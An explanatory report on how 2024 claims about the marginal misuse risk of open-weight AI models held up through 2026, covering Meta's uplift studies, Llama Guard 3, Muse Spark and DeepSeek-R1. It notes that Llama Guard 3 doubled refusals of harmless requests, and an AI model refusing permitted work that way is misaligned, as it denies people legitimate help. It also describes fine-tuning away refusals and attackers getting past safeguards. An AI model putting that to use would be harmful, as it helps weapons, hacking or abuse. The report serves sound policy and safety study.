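# Marginal risk and open-weight AI models: how the 2024 claims fared, 2024 to 2026

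## What the 2024 papers claimed about open-weight models

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. Examples include GPT-4, which writes text, and Stable Diffusion, which makes images. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. An open-weight model, such as Meta's 2023 text model Llama 2, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a closed model, such as GPT-4, only through the developer's own service, which lets the developer watch for abuse and cut users off.

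The argument over whether to release model weights began before ChatGPT. In 2019 OpenAI worried that its text model GPT-2 would help people mass-produce disinformation, so it released the model in stages between February and November, and found no evidence of misuse during that time. In August 2022 Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion with filters against pornography. Users got round the filters, and sexual images of real people, made without their consent, soon spread online. In March 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers under a non-commercial licence. The weights leaked, and two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak. That October President Biden signed an executive order directing the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, to report on the benefits and risks of open-weight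 models.

Researchers led from Stanford and Princeton contributed three publications to this debate. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published the first, an issue brief for policymakers titled *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), on 13 December 2023. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), a research paper dated 27 February 2024, is the fullest of the three. A three-page article in *Science* with the same title as the brief (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) followed on 11 October 2024. All three use "open foundation model" for what this report calls an open-weight model.

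### Five properties of open-weight models

In their brief, Bommasani and colleagues described a gradient of release, from models nobody outside the company can use (Google DeepMind's Flamingo), through models available through a web page or programming interface, to models whose weights, code and data are all public (EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX). They drew the line between open and closed models at whether the weights are public, because a developer who has published them no longer controls how the model is used. A licence can forbid certain uses, but someone with bad intentions can ignore it.

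Kapoor and colleagues then named five properties that separate models on the open side of that line from closed ones.

Open-weight models are accessible to more people. A developer can try to restrict who downloads the weights, but such limits are hard to enforce, as the LLaMA leak showed. Some people still lack the expertise to use the models or can't afford the computing power.

Open-weight models also allow far more customisation. Users can compress the model to run on a smaller machine, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data. Fine-tuning can add skills or remove the refusals the developer built in. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, and researchers had already shown that customers could weaken safeguards that way too.

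People can run an open-weight model on their own hardware, so they don't need to send data to the developer. Hospitals and banks care about this because their data is confidential.

The developer of an open-weight model can stop offering the download, but it cannot recall the copies already made, and users can share those with each other.

Finally, the developer cannot easily monitor use. Kapoor and colleagues distinguished three places where an open-weight model might run: a private computer, a general cloud service, and a platform that specialises in hosting models. By default the developer cannot see how the model is used in any of them. The specialised hosts at least know which models their customers use, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them.

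"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" attributed benefits to the same properties: more people get a say in what a model may do, firms that build on models compete more, and outside scientists can examine the model and repeat experiments on it. The paper qualified most of these benefits. Without the training data, for instance, researchers cannot use the weights to study how a bias got into the model. Open release also does little for competition at the top of the market, since training the Llama 2 models would have cost an estimated $6 million or so at February 2024 cloud prices.

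### Marginal risk and its baselines

The central idea in all this work is marginal risk, the extra risk from deliberate misuse that open-weight models create beyond what people could already do. The two baselines for comparison are closed models and pre-existing technology such as web search.

Their standard example is a study that Gopal and colleagues at MIT published in October 2023, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* They examined what a malicious user could learn from an open-weight model about obtaining dangerous pathogens, and advised policymakers that avoiding the spread of model weights appeared necessary to prevent mass harm. They did not check how much of the same information a person could find online. In a blog post accompanying the February paper, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues called this study "a cautionary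 tale" and contrasted it with two others, from the RAND Corporation and OpenAI, that did make the comparison. Neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with only the internet at finding the information an attacker would need.

That is good evidence against the inference Gopal and colleagues drew from their data, but weaker evidence about the danger itself. Both follow-up studies measured access to information, and a statistically insignificant result does not rule out a modest effect. Kapoor and colleagues noted in a footnote that information may not be the main obstacle to such an attack, in which case the useful interventions come later, in the laboratory and the supply of materials.

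The two baselines measure different things. Comparing an open model with web search shows whether it lets someone do something they could not do by searching. Comparing it with a closed model of similar ability shows how much the closed developer's control matters, because that developer can refuse requests, monitor use and ban users. The paper did not assume that this control works well, and said analysts should examine how often people bypass closed models' safeguards by prompting before crediting closed release with safety. In the brief, Bommasani and colleagues had said outright that the safeguards of the time could not withstand adversarial attacks.

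The framework's steps cover risks and defences "absent open foundation models", so they assess open-weight models as a class. Anyone judging a single new release when many open-weight models already exist has to decide whether to include the earlier ones in the baseline. If they are included, each release can look harmless compared with the one before it while the total risk keeps growing. Kapoor and colleagues expected people to use the framework on individual releases as capabilities improved, and they allowed for "other relevant reference points" besides the two they named, but they set no rule for whether to count earlier open-weight releases.

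### The six steps, worked through on two cases

The paper sets out six steps, adapted from threat modelling in computer security, for assessing a misuse vector, meaning one specific way of causing deliberate harm. It applies them to the automated discovery of software flaws and to non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images made by altering pictures of a real person without consent.

To identify the threat, the analyst names the attack vector and says who would carry it out and with what resources, since a lone hacker and a state agency work differently. For software flaws, the actors range from individuals to small groups to states. For sexual imagery, they are mostly individuals, or groups that gather on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram. Their victims include people they know and public figures.

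**Existing risk** is how bad things would be without open-weight models. Software attackers already have an advantage because they need only one working flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them. Attackers have also had fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs until something breaks, for decades. People used Photoshop and later face-swapping programs to make sexual imagery, and a single Telegram bot based on older techniques had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020.

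**Existing defences.** Companies protect software in layers so that one flaw does not expose everything. They run the same flaw-finding tools as attackers on their own code and pay outsiders to report flaws. Victims of fake sexual images had much less protection. The software that makes these images runs on ordinary computers and had already spread widely, so the practical defence was to remove images after they appeared, for example through StopNCII, a service that coordinates takedowns across platforms.

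The two cases differ at the step of looking for evidence of marginal risk. The paper found no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for software flaws with open-weight models. Sellers on the dark web advertised such tools, but it was unclear whether these used open-weight models. Closed models also offered no clear advantage in control, because searching code for flaws is usually legitimate work and a developer would struggle to tell attackers from security engineers. In a small demonstration, ChatGPT and Llama 2 both found a recently reported flaw in a piece of code.

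For sexual imagery, the evidence did suggest that open-weight models added risk, and incidents had already harmed people. Users could fine-tune an open-weight image model to depict a specific person, and once someone had shared such a model, people without skill could use it far more easily than Photoshop. Users could also remove the guardrails from open models, while developers of closed models could enforce theirs.

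**How easily society can defend against the added risk.** Defenders can use language models as well. Google had used them to widen the coverage of its fuzzing project for open-source software and to help explain suspicious files. The paper also predicted that defenders would gain more than attackers from fast automated analysis, since they have better access to their own systems. Image models were small enough to run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so the paper judged it generally infeasible to stop their spread. It described cracking down on models tailored to abuse and on the distribution of the images as feasible, but called the effectiveness of the proposed laws uncertain.

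**Assumptions and uncertainties.** For software flaws, the paper assumed that defenders would keep better access to state-of-the-art tools than attackers and would spend money on using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. For imagery, it assumed that people would go on misusing the models already released, whatever safeguards future models carried.

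Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk of open-weight models was low for automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for sexual imagery, though they called both analyses preliminary. The conclusion about imagery is better supported because it is based on documented harm. The conclusion about software flaws is based on a lack of known cases, an analogy with earlier tools, and a forecast about who will have the better tools. It also does not apply to cyberattacks in general. They wrote that malware creation needs its own analysis and complained that people who discuss the "cybersecurity risk" of open models tend to lump different threats together.

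The brief had covered more kinds of misuse, though less rigorously. Bommasani and colleagues argued that disinformation is limited by the difficulty of getting false content in front of people, which social media platforms can influence, rather than the difficulty of producing it. They argued similarly that in spear-phishing (fraud through emails written for a particular target) the attached malware does the damage, and that mail filters, browsers and operating systems stop much of it regardless of who wrote the email. They said it was unclear whether voice-cloning scams worked better than traditional ones, but that closed developers could at least deter some abuse by requiring a credit card and tracing audio back to an account.

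### How seven earlier studies scored

Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to assess other researchers' work. They picked one study for each of seven misuse vectors and marked whether it completed each step clearly, partially or not at all.

| Misuse vector | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | Ease of defence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear-phishing | clear | partial | absent | absent | partial | absent |
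| Cybersecurity | partial | absent | partial | absent | partial | absent |
| Disinformation | clear | partial | absent | absent | partial | clear |
| Biosecurity | clear | absent | partial | absent | absent | absent |
| Voice-cloning scams | clear | partial | partial | partial | partial | clear |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | clear | partial | absent | partial | partial | absent |
| Child sexual abuse material | clear | clear | clear | clear | clear | clear |

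Six of the seven studies were incomplete, and four offered no evidence of marginal risk. The biosecurity study is the one from MIT. The spear-phishing study is Hazell (2023), *Large Language Models Can Be Used To Effectively Scale Spear Phishing Campaigns*, which showed that a language model helps people write convincing emails in bulk. It was marked down because it did not analyse whether those emails would get past the protections in mail services and operating systems. A reader of the newsletter AI as Normal Technology objected that showing that attacks scale should count as some evidence, and a reply there said that Hazell's result was about the creation of content. The objection has some force, because if more good emails go out and the filters catch a constant share, more get through. The grade is fair only if the filters, or some other step in the attack, offset the increase, and nobody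 had measured that.

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated how much money propagandists would save on writing. The graders replied that running fake accounts and evading moderation probably costs much more than writing. Lakatos (2023), in *A Revealing Picture*, traced the growth of "undressing" services to open-weight image models. The graders gave it only partial marks because it did not compare those models with closed models or Photoshop.

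Only one study satisfied every step, and it found a real added risk from open release. In *Generative ML and CSAM* (2023), Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff found as a baseline that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the child sexual abuse material on the forums they analysed. They tied most of the computer-generated images to Stable Diffusion, explained why open weights made monitoring and watermarking hard, and reviewed the available defences and their weaknesses.

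Kapoor and colleagues wrote that a study with an incomplete score could not by itself demonstrate an increased marginal risk, but was not necessarily flawed. They chose one study per vector and did not require it to compare open models with anything, so several studies lost marks on a question their researchers had never set out to answer. The voice-cloning row is based on a 2019 paper by Ovadya and Whittlestone on release practices in machine learning research. "Six of seven" therefore describes seven hand-picked works, not the wider literature.

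The cybersecurity row grades *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler, Moulange and colleagues, 2023), which described the threat of AI-written malware in broad terms and offered no evidence of incidents. Its main argument, however, was that the risks of release grow with capability, and Seger and colleagues expected that some highly capable models should one day not be open-sourced. Low marks for evidence in early 2024 do not refute that argument, and Kapoor and colleagues, who proposed the framework, did not claim otherwise. They warned in their blog post that minimal marginal risk today is not "absolute evidence" that risks will not arise once the underlying assumptions change. The two groups differ mainly over what to do before there is evidence of harm. Seger's group wanted careful deliberation before each release of a highly capable model, while Kapoor's wanted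 proof of harm before governments put heavy burdens on open developers.

### The limits the authors stated, and who they were

Kapoor and colleagues said their framework was not a complete guide to release decisions, because it offers no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its marginal risk or to count what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed. They also noted that it covers only known risks and makes no allowance for "unknown unknowns", and that it can reveal a need for model developers, hosting sites and social media platforms to act together but cannot make them do so. In a footnote, they added that they had not considered scenarios in which AI systems themselves take over. Accidents also fall outside the framework, because they defined marginal risk in terms of intentional misuse.

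The February paper had 25 authors from 16 organisations, according to its project page, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Most worked at universities or non-profits. But Joelle Pineau was at Meta, which publishes the Llama models; Yacine Jernite was at Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open-weight models; and Peter Cihon was at GitHub, which hosts open-source code. Others came from EleutherAI, which builds open models, from Mozilla AI and from the Open Source Initiative. The paper carries the usual notice that the views are the authors' own.

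These affiliations do not seem to have biased the findings on particular harms. The paper reported the damage from open image models without softening it, and acknowledged that many of the benefits lacked evidence too. If the affiliations influenced the paper at all, it was in where it placed the burden of proof. It asked policymakers to impose burdens on open developers only with sufficient justification, which favours release when evidence is scarce.

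### What they claimed and what others took from it

In the February paper, Kapoor and colleagues' main claim was that existing research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open-weight models, relative to older technology, across several misuse vectors such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. They judged the risk low "in some cases", but automated flaw-finding is the only one they worked out in full. Bommasani and colleagues had made the same distinction in the brief two months earlier, where they called the weakness of the evidence "striking" but wrote that this "does not mean that open foundation models pose no risk".

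*Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, the AI as Normal Technology newsletter post that announced the brief, called the evidence for biological and cyber risks "overstated". That is a harsher judgment than "insufficient" and easier to take as reassurance, but the post also recommended investing in early-warning indicators for future risks.

NTIA cited the brief when it asked the public for comments. Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA’s Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024), submitted by Stanford scholars in March, urged policymakers to consider marginal risk. The researchers had found only that studies had not shown uplift, meaning a measured improvement in what people can do when they have the model. NTIA's subsequent report went further, stating that no current model, open or closed, offered any uplift over the internet on tasks related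 to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although it added that future models might change this. NTIA was more cautious about the overall balance, judging that models were changing too fast for anyone to conclude whether open weights brought more marginal risk than benefit.

Other summaries kept closer to the original. The proceedings of a Columbia University meeting, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), accurately summarise the paper as finding current evidence lacking in many cases. Tech Brew (2024), introducing an interview with Bommasani about the *Science* article, described its question as how much marginal risk open models pose relative to closed ones, which omits the second baseline. By 2026, risk guidance routinely included marginal risk. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a release that merely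 replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk, but most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with such baselines. If that is right, the 2024 complaint about missing evidence still applied two years later.

These papers do not make the familiar argument that releasing open-weight models adds little risk because they trail the best closed ones. Neither the brief nor the February paper gives a figure for the lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match what a closed model could do. *Position: On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) is the conference version, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July. Its abstract makes the same claims as before, with Llama 3 replacing Llama 2 as the example. The abstract of the *Science* article is about whether open models pose "distinct risks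 to society" and does not mention lag either.

The lag between open and closed models still matters to the papers' case. TIME reported that how policymakers should respond to open models depends on whether this gap is shrinking or widening. The gap also affects the assumption behind the conclusion about software flaws. When open models trail by a wide margin, defenders can use a stronger closed model for some time before attackers can download its equal. As the gap closes, defenders lose that head start and have to rely on their other advantages, such as access to their own systems and the money to fix what they find.

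### The claims to test

The claims below can be checked against the releases and events of 2024 to 2026. Most come from the papers, but the one about lag comes from the wider debate.

- **Biology.** Open-weight text models give a would-be attacker no significant help beyond what the internet offers, and practical laboratory skill remains the harder obstacle. The authors regarded the evidence of danger as weak and left the question open.
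- **Cyberattack.** Open-weight models add little risk through the automated discovery of software flaws. The authors gave no verdict on malware or on other stages of an attack.
- **Text-based deception.** Disinformation and spear-phishing depend mainly on distribution and on getting past technical defences, so cheaper writing adds little harm.
- **Synthetic media.** Open-weight image models add considerable risk of sexual imagery made without consent, and defences against it are hard to build. The added risk from voice cloning was unknown.
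- **Lag.** Open-weight models stay far enough behind closed ones for the delay to matter. The papers contain no estimate of it.
- **Defenders' access.** Defenders keep better access to state-of-the-art tools than attackers, and invest in using them.

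## Llama 3.1 405B and Meta's tests of added risk, 2024

On 23 July 2024 Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a text model with 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it with almost fifty times as much computation as the largest Llama 2 and said it matched leading closed models. The release was the first large test of the 2024 position because anyone could now download a model close to those OpenAI and Anthropic were selling.

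*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) supports the comparison with a table of test scores, excerpted below. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 73.3 | 64.8 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
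| MATH (competition mathematics) | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |

Llama 3.1 405B beat the older GPT-4 on all four tests and scored slightly below GPT-4o on each. The tests consist of exam questions, so they measure general ability and don't directly measure the potential for misuse.

Meta published the weights of both the base model and a version trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The base model had no trained refusals to remove. Few individuals could run either version at home. At full precision, the model did not fit in the memory of a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta had to spread it across sixteen chips.

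Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order both singled out models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* gives the thresholds as 10²⁵ operations in the Act and 10²⁶ in the order, so the model exceeded only the European one.

### The weapons-planning study

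Meta ran two uplift studies on its Llama 3 models, one on chemical and biological weapons and one on hacking. Both included a condition in which people used the internet without a language model, the comparison Kapoor and colleagues had found missing from the MIT study on pathogens.

In the weapons study, teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack. Each team had either two people with no formal training or two with some training and practical experience. The control teams could use only the internet. The other teams also had a Llama 3 model with web search, the ability to run code, and a tool for searching hundreds of relevant scientific papers that Meta had loaded in advance.

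Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored each plan on four stages of an attack, from obtaining an agent to delivering it. They judged the plan's scientific accuracy and detail, and how likely it was to escape detection and succeed. To reduce bias, Meta used a Delphi process, in which experts revise their scores over several rounds. It then combined the scores into one per plan.

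The teams with Llama did not score significantly better than the teams without it. This held separately for the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter models and for chemical and biological scenarios. Meta concluded that the release had a low risk of making chemical or biological attacks more likely.

Meta gave the model tools and a library, which was a strength of the design because the study tested something closer to what a determined user would assemble than a bare chatbot. Meta said a preliminary study had shown that the sample was large enough for statistical analysis, but it published neither the number of teams nor their scores, so nobody outside the company can work out how large a benefit the study would have missed.

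The result fit the other evidence of the time. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review published in December 2024, found that every study with an internet-only comparison had reported an increase in risk too small to be statistically significant. One of them, the RAND study, had 45 participants. Meta's study covered only written plans, not laboratory work, which a later trial with novices examined.

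### The hacking study

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the hacking study in much more detail. Of the 141 Meta employees who volunteered, 62 finished. Half had experience in offensive security, and half were technical staff without it.

Each participant spent an hour trying to break into a practice computer using a search engine, then an hour on a different practice computer using both a search engine and Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers randomised which computer came first. They gave participants an unmoderated version of the model and did not tell them which model it was. They split the attack into four phases, from scanning the network to taking full control of the machine, and checked each participant's terminal records to confirm which they had completed.

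The novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, a gain of 22%. On phases they completed both times, they were about nine minutes faster with the model. No novice reached full control of a machine in either hour. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model. Neither difference in completion was statistically significant. The p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the model made no difference, was 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts.

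Participants thought the model helped them more than it measurably did. Twenty-two of the 31 novices and 17 of the 31 experts thought they had learned faster or more efficiently with it. How much a person felt helped correlated only very weakly with how much faster they worked.

All participants used the model in their second hour, when techniques carried over from the first may have improved their results. Time pressure may have worsened their results in that hour if the session overran into a scheduled meeting. Both practice computers were among the easiest on the training site that supplied them, so the study provides little evidence about harder targets.

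### What studies of this size can detect

Wan and colleagues stated that the sample was smaller than they wanted and that only large effects would have shown up. A rough calculation gives an idea of how large. When researchers compare completion rates in two equal groups, a standard formula gives the number of completed phases, d, that they need for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level:

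d = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln h)²

Here h is the completion rate with the model divided by the rate without it. The novices completed 71 phases across the two hours, and setting d = 71 gives an h of about 1.9, so the model would have had to almost double their pace for the study to detect the gain reliably. Detecting a true gain of 22% in pace would have required around 800 completed phases. These numbers are approximate because the formula treats every phase as independent, which they were not. Even so, they show that the study could rule out a dramatic benefit but was too small to distinguish a useful one from none.

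Both studies compared Llama plus the internet with the internet alone, and neither had a group using a closed model such as GPT-4. They therefore did not test whether publishing the weights is riskier than offering the same model through a monitored service. The difference would hardly matter if Llama gave no help, but it would matter a lot if Llama gave a modest benefit that the studies were too small to detect, because Meta can't withdraw that benefit from someone who has the weights.

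Wan and colleagues compared Llama with closed models in automated tests. In the spear-phishing test, a language model played the victim in 250 simulated conversations per model. Four people also rated a small sample for persuasiveness on a five-point scale. They gave GPT-4 Turbo about 2.9, Llama 3.1 405B 2.62, and Mixtral 8x22B, an older open-weight model, 1.53. An automated judge rated GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen 2 72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, significantly more successful than Llama at getting the simulated victim to comply.

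The researchers inferred from this that Llama was unlikely to pose a greater risk to third parties than the alternatives people already had. This marginal-risk argument includes earlier open-weight models in the baseline, a choice Kapoor and colleagues had left undecided. Llama adds little risk to a baseline that includes Qwen 2. If the baseline is only GPT-4 Turbo, the test scores are close, but the two models are still not equivalent because OpenAI can ban a customer who writes phishing emails.

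The remaining tests measured what Llama could do without a human operator. In 85 attempts at a simulated ransomware attack, the model could map the network, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. It did better on small practice programs with deliberate flaws, where it beat GPT-4 Turbo by 22% or 23% (the paper gives both figures). Wan and colleagues called this incremental progress and saw no evidence that any AI system beat existing tools at finding flaws in real software.

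They also warned that skilled users who fine-tuned the model or built better software around it might get further. This is a bigger problem for open-weight models than for closed ones, because Meta tested Llama with the simple methods available in mid-2024, and people could keep improving those methods for as long as they had copies of the model.

Meta released a separate filter, Llama Guard 3, which checks both requests and answers. In English it cut harmful responses by 86% but roughly doubled the rate at which the system refused harmless requests. Wan and colleagues recommended it to cloud companies that host Llama, but a person running their own copy can leave it out. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, whose signatories included Kapoor and Yann LeCun of Meta, has the same gap. It argued that safety is a property of the whole system around a model more than of the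 model itself. That is reasonable when a responsible company runs the system, but system-level safeguards offer little protection when an attacker does.

### NTIA's report

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) came out on 30 July, a week after Llama 3.1 405B. NTIA had asked for public comments in February, so those comments concerned earlier models.

The law firm Akin explained in *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that NTIA had used a "marginal risk analysis", which leaves out the general risks of AI. NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict the wide availability of weights. According to the advocacy group Public Knowledge, NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions.

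NTIA recommended monitoring instead of restrictions, in three stages. The government would first collect evidence, which according to FedScoop could mean encouraging standards, supporting safety research and, if appropriate, compelling audits and disclosures, including from developers of closed models. It would then evaluate that evidence. The Benton Institute's summary of the recommendations lists three tasks for this stage: measuring how long open models take to match the capabilities of closed ones, developing benchmarks and definitions that could trigger action, and keeping enough expertise in government to do the work. Finally, the government could act, including by restricting access to models.

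So NTIA gave the lag between closed and open-weight models an official role that it did not have in the papers by Kapoor and Bommasani. The reasoning was presumably that if dangerous capabilities appear in closed models first, officials can study them there and decide what to do before an open-weight model catches up. That works only if the lag is longer than the government needs to notice, decide and respond, and the scores in Meta's table suggested that the lag in general ability was already short.

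Like Kapoor and colleagues, NTIA put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions. But it also had a plan for checking whether restrictions had become justified, which makes waiting for evidence easier to defend.

### Meta's closed flagship

Meta published both of its accounts on the day of the release, so neither contains evidence of what people later did with Llama 3.1. Meta also cannot observe private copies, so a lack of known attacks would be weak evidence that none had happened. Less than two years after the release, Meta kept its best model closed.

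On 6 April 2026 Axios reported, in *Scoop: Meta to open source versions of its next AI models*, that Meta was about to release its first models developed under Alexandr Wang, the Scale AI co-founder whom Zuckerberg had hired to lead Meta's AI work. Meta planned to offer open versions eventually, but first wanted to keep some parts proprietary and to make sure the open versions did not "add new levels of safety risk". The safety condition is close to a marginal-risk test.

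Muse Spark followed on 8 April. Bloomberg, in *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026), called it a pivot from Meta's open-source strategy. Meta used the model in its own apps and offered outside access only to selected partners. Fortune (2026) noted that this made it more closed than its rivals' paid models. Meta said it hoped to open future versions.

Wang later gave safety as the reason. He told Bloomberg that the model "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", particularly in biology, according to Telecom Live's *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy*. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, supports his main point. Before safeguards, Meta rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological harm because it could not rule out that a public deployment would materially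 contribute to an attack. It rated the model "moderate or lower" after adding refusals, systems for detecting persistent abuse, and long-term monitoring of suspicious users.

Several of those measures depend on Meta running the model. According to its launch post, Meta had also filtered dangerous material out of the training data. That protection would survive if Meta published the weights, but refusals learned in training would last only until someone fine-tuned them away, and Meta would lose monitoring and account-level detection. This makes Wang's explanation coherent, because the same model could be acceptable on Meta's servers and too risky as a download.

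The report also compares Muse Spark with three unnamed open-source models on what Meta considered the bottlenecks in a chemical or biological attack. One of the open models scored 56.3 on biological threats against Muse Spark's 50.0, and the two tied at 92.0 on operational execution. Muse Spark led on chemical threats, 66.7 to 53.3. The other two open models scored far lower on nearly everything. If the baseline includes existing open-weight models, publishing Muse Spark would have added little on two of these three measures. Meta still rated it high risk. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets thresholds by how much a model would help someone carry out a threat scenario.

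When Meta tested social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up information or access, it compared Muse Spark only with open-weight models because the closed models refused too many of the requests. This is slight evidence that closed developers' controls had some effect by 2026, at least against direct requests. Bommasani and colleagues had written in 2023 that safeguards could not withstand adversarial attacks, and in Meta's tests more persistent attackers still succeeded 32% to 45% of the time against Muse Spark, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

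Safety was probably not the only reason for the change. Fortune (2026) observed that the Llama models had won Meta influence while rivals earned more by selling access. A September 2026 study by the analyst firm RedMonk, summarised by the Japanese technology site @IT, suggested that unclear economics may explain why some developers moved from open to closed models. RedMonk also noted that Meta never published the weights of Behemoth, a later Llama model, so Meta's retreat from open weights seems to have begun before Muse Spark.

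Meta changed course again on 10 August 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model distilled from Muse Spark, and promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026). The promise is hard to reconcile with Wang's explanation. A month earlier, in its evaluation of Muse Spark 1.1, Meta (2026) had said that it could not rule out "high risk" in either the chemical and biological domain or cybersecurity if the model had no safeguards. Meta might be able to make version 1.2 safe to release as a download, for instance by filtering its training data more heavily, but publishing the weights would remove some of the measures it had credited with lowering the risk.

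### Which claims the release supported

The release gave limited support to the claim about biology. People with Llama 3 did not write significantly better attack plans than people with only the internet, but Meta withheld the numbers that would show how strong that finding is. The finding applies only to the models of mid-2024. Meta's rating of Muse Spark shows that the company no longer assumed the same result for its newer models, though it based the rating on test scores, not on a new trial with human participants.

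The evidence on cyberattacks fits the claim that open-weight models added little risk through automated discovery of software flaws. Llama 3.1 405B solved toy problems but failed at realistic attacks. The hacking study also covered areas where Kapoor and colleagues had reached no conclusion, and there it could rule out only a very large benefit for novices.

Meta did not properly test the claim that easily generated text does little harm because distribution and technical defences are the real obstacles. It measured how persuasive the messages were to a simulated victim, but no message had to pass a mail filter or reach a real person. The tests did not cover synthetic media, since Meta had not yet released the versions of Llama 3 that handled images and speech.

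Meta gave away the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which came within a few points of GPT-4o on standard benchmarks. The case for the safety of open release could therefore no longer rest on the common assumption that open-weight models were obviously worse. Meta's tests of added risk did not address whether defenders would keep better access to the strongest tools over the following two years.

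## DeepSeek-R1 and the tests outsiders ran on it, 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a reasoning model, meaning a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI had previewed the first prominent reasoning model, o1, four months earlier, but customers could use it only through OpenAI's service. Meta's studies with human participants had compared Llama with the internet. They had not tested what a release adds when a closed model of similar ability already exists and refuses far more requests, as was the case with R1.

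### A near match for o1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek built the model by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. The model attempted each problem many times, and training made attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. Fixed rules can check answers in maths and programming, so an early version called R1-Zero could learn without worked solutions from people. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and more rounds of training.

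R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems and o1 solved 79.2%. GPT-4o, which answers without writing out long reasoning first, solved 9.3%. On AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after DeepSeek had trained R1, R1 scored 75% and o1 scored 80%. DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024, so R1's lag behind o1 in competition mathematics was about five weeks, or four months counting from the release of o1-preview.

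R1 matched o1 on a narrower range of tasks than those scores suggest. DeepSeek had trained R1 to solve competition problems with checkable answers. R1 scored slightly below o1 on broad knowledge tests, and Guo and colleagues acknowledged that it could not use tools such as search engines and was little better than DeepSeek's previous model at software engineering. Someone who wanted a model to carry out a cyberattack would need it to be good at both tool use and software engineering.

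DeepSeek also published six smaller models, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It made them by distillation, training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples generated with R1. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 72.6% of the AIME 2024 problems, against 63.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini, and needed far less hardware to run than the full R1.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), whose writers included Bommasani and Kapoor, came out the same month as R1, but its text was finished on 5 December 2024, too early to cover the model. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, added a note that cited R1 as a sign that researchers were lowering the cost of models that use more computing power on each question.

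### What DeepSeek disclosed about safety

In a February 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers of open-weight models to disclose which responsible-AI measures they took themselves and which they left to companies building on the model. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper covered training, test scores and failed experiments, but had no section on safety.

DeepSeek filled much of that gap in a revised version, which *Nature* published in September 2025. By then people had been downloading the weights for eight months. DeepSeek collected some of the safety scores in April, so at least part of the published evaluation came after the release.

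Guo and colleagues described a filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service. It checks each user's question against a list of keywords and sends any exchange with a match to another DeepSeek model, which decides whether to withdraw the answer. They published that model's instructions and recommended that anyone offering R1 as a service build something similar. Kapoor and colleagues had asked to see this division of responsibilities between a model's developer and those who deploy it.

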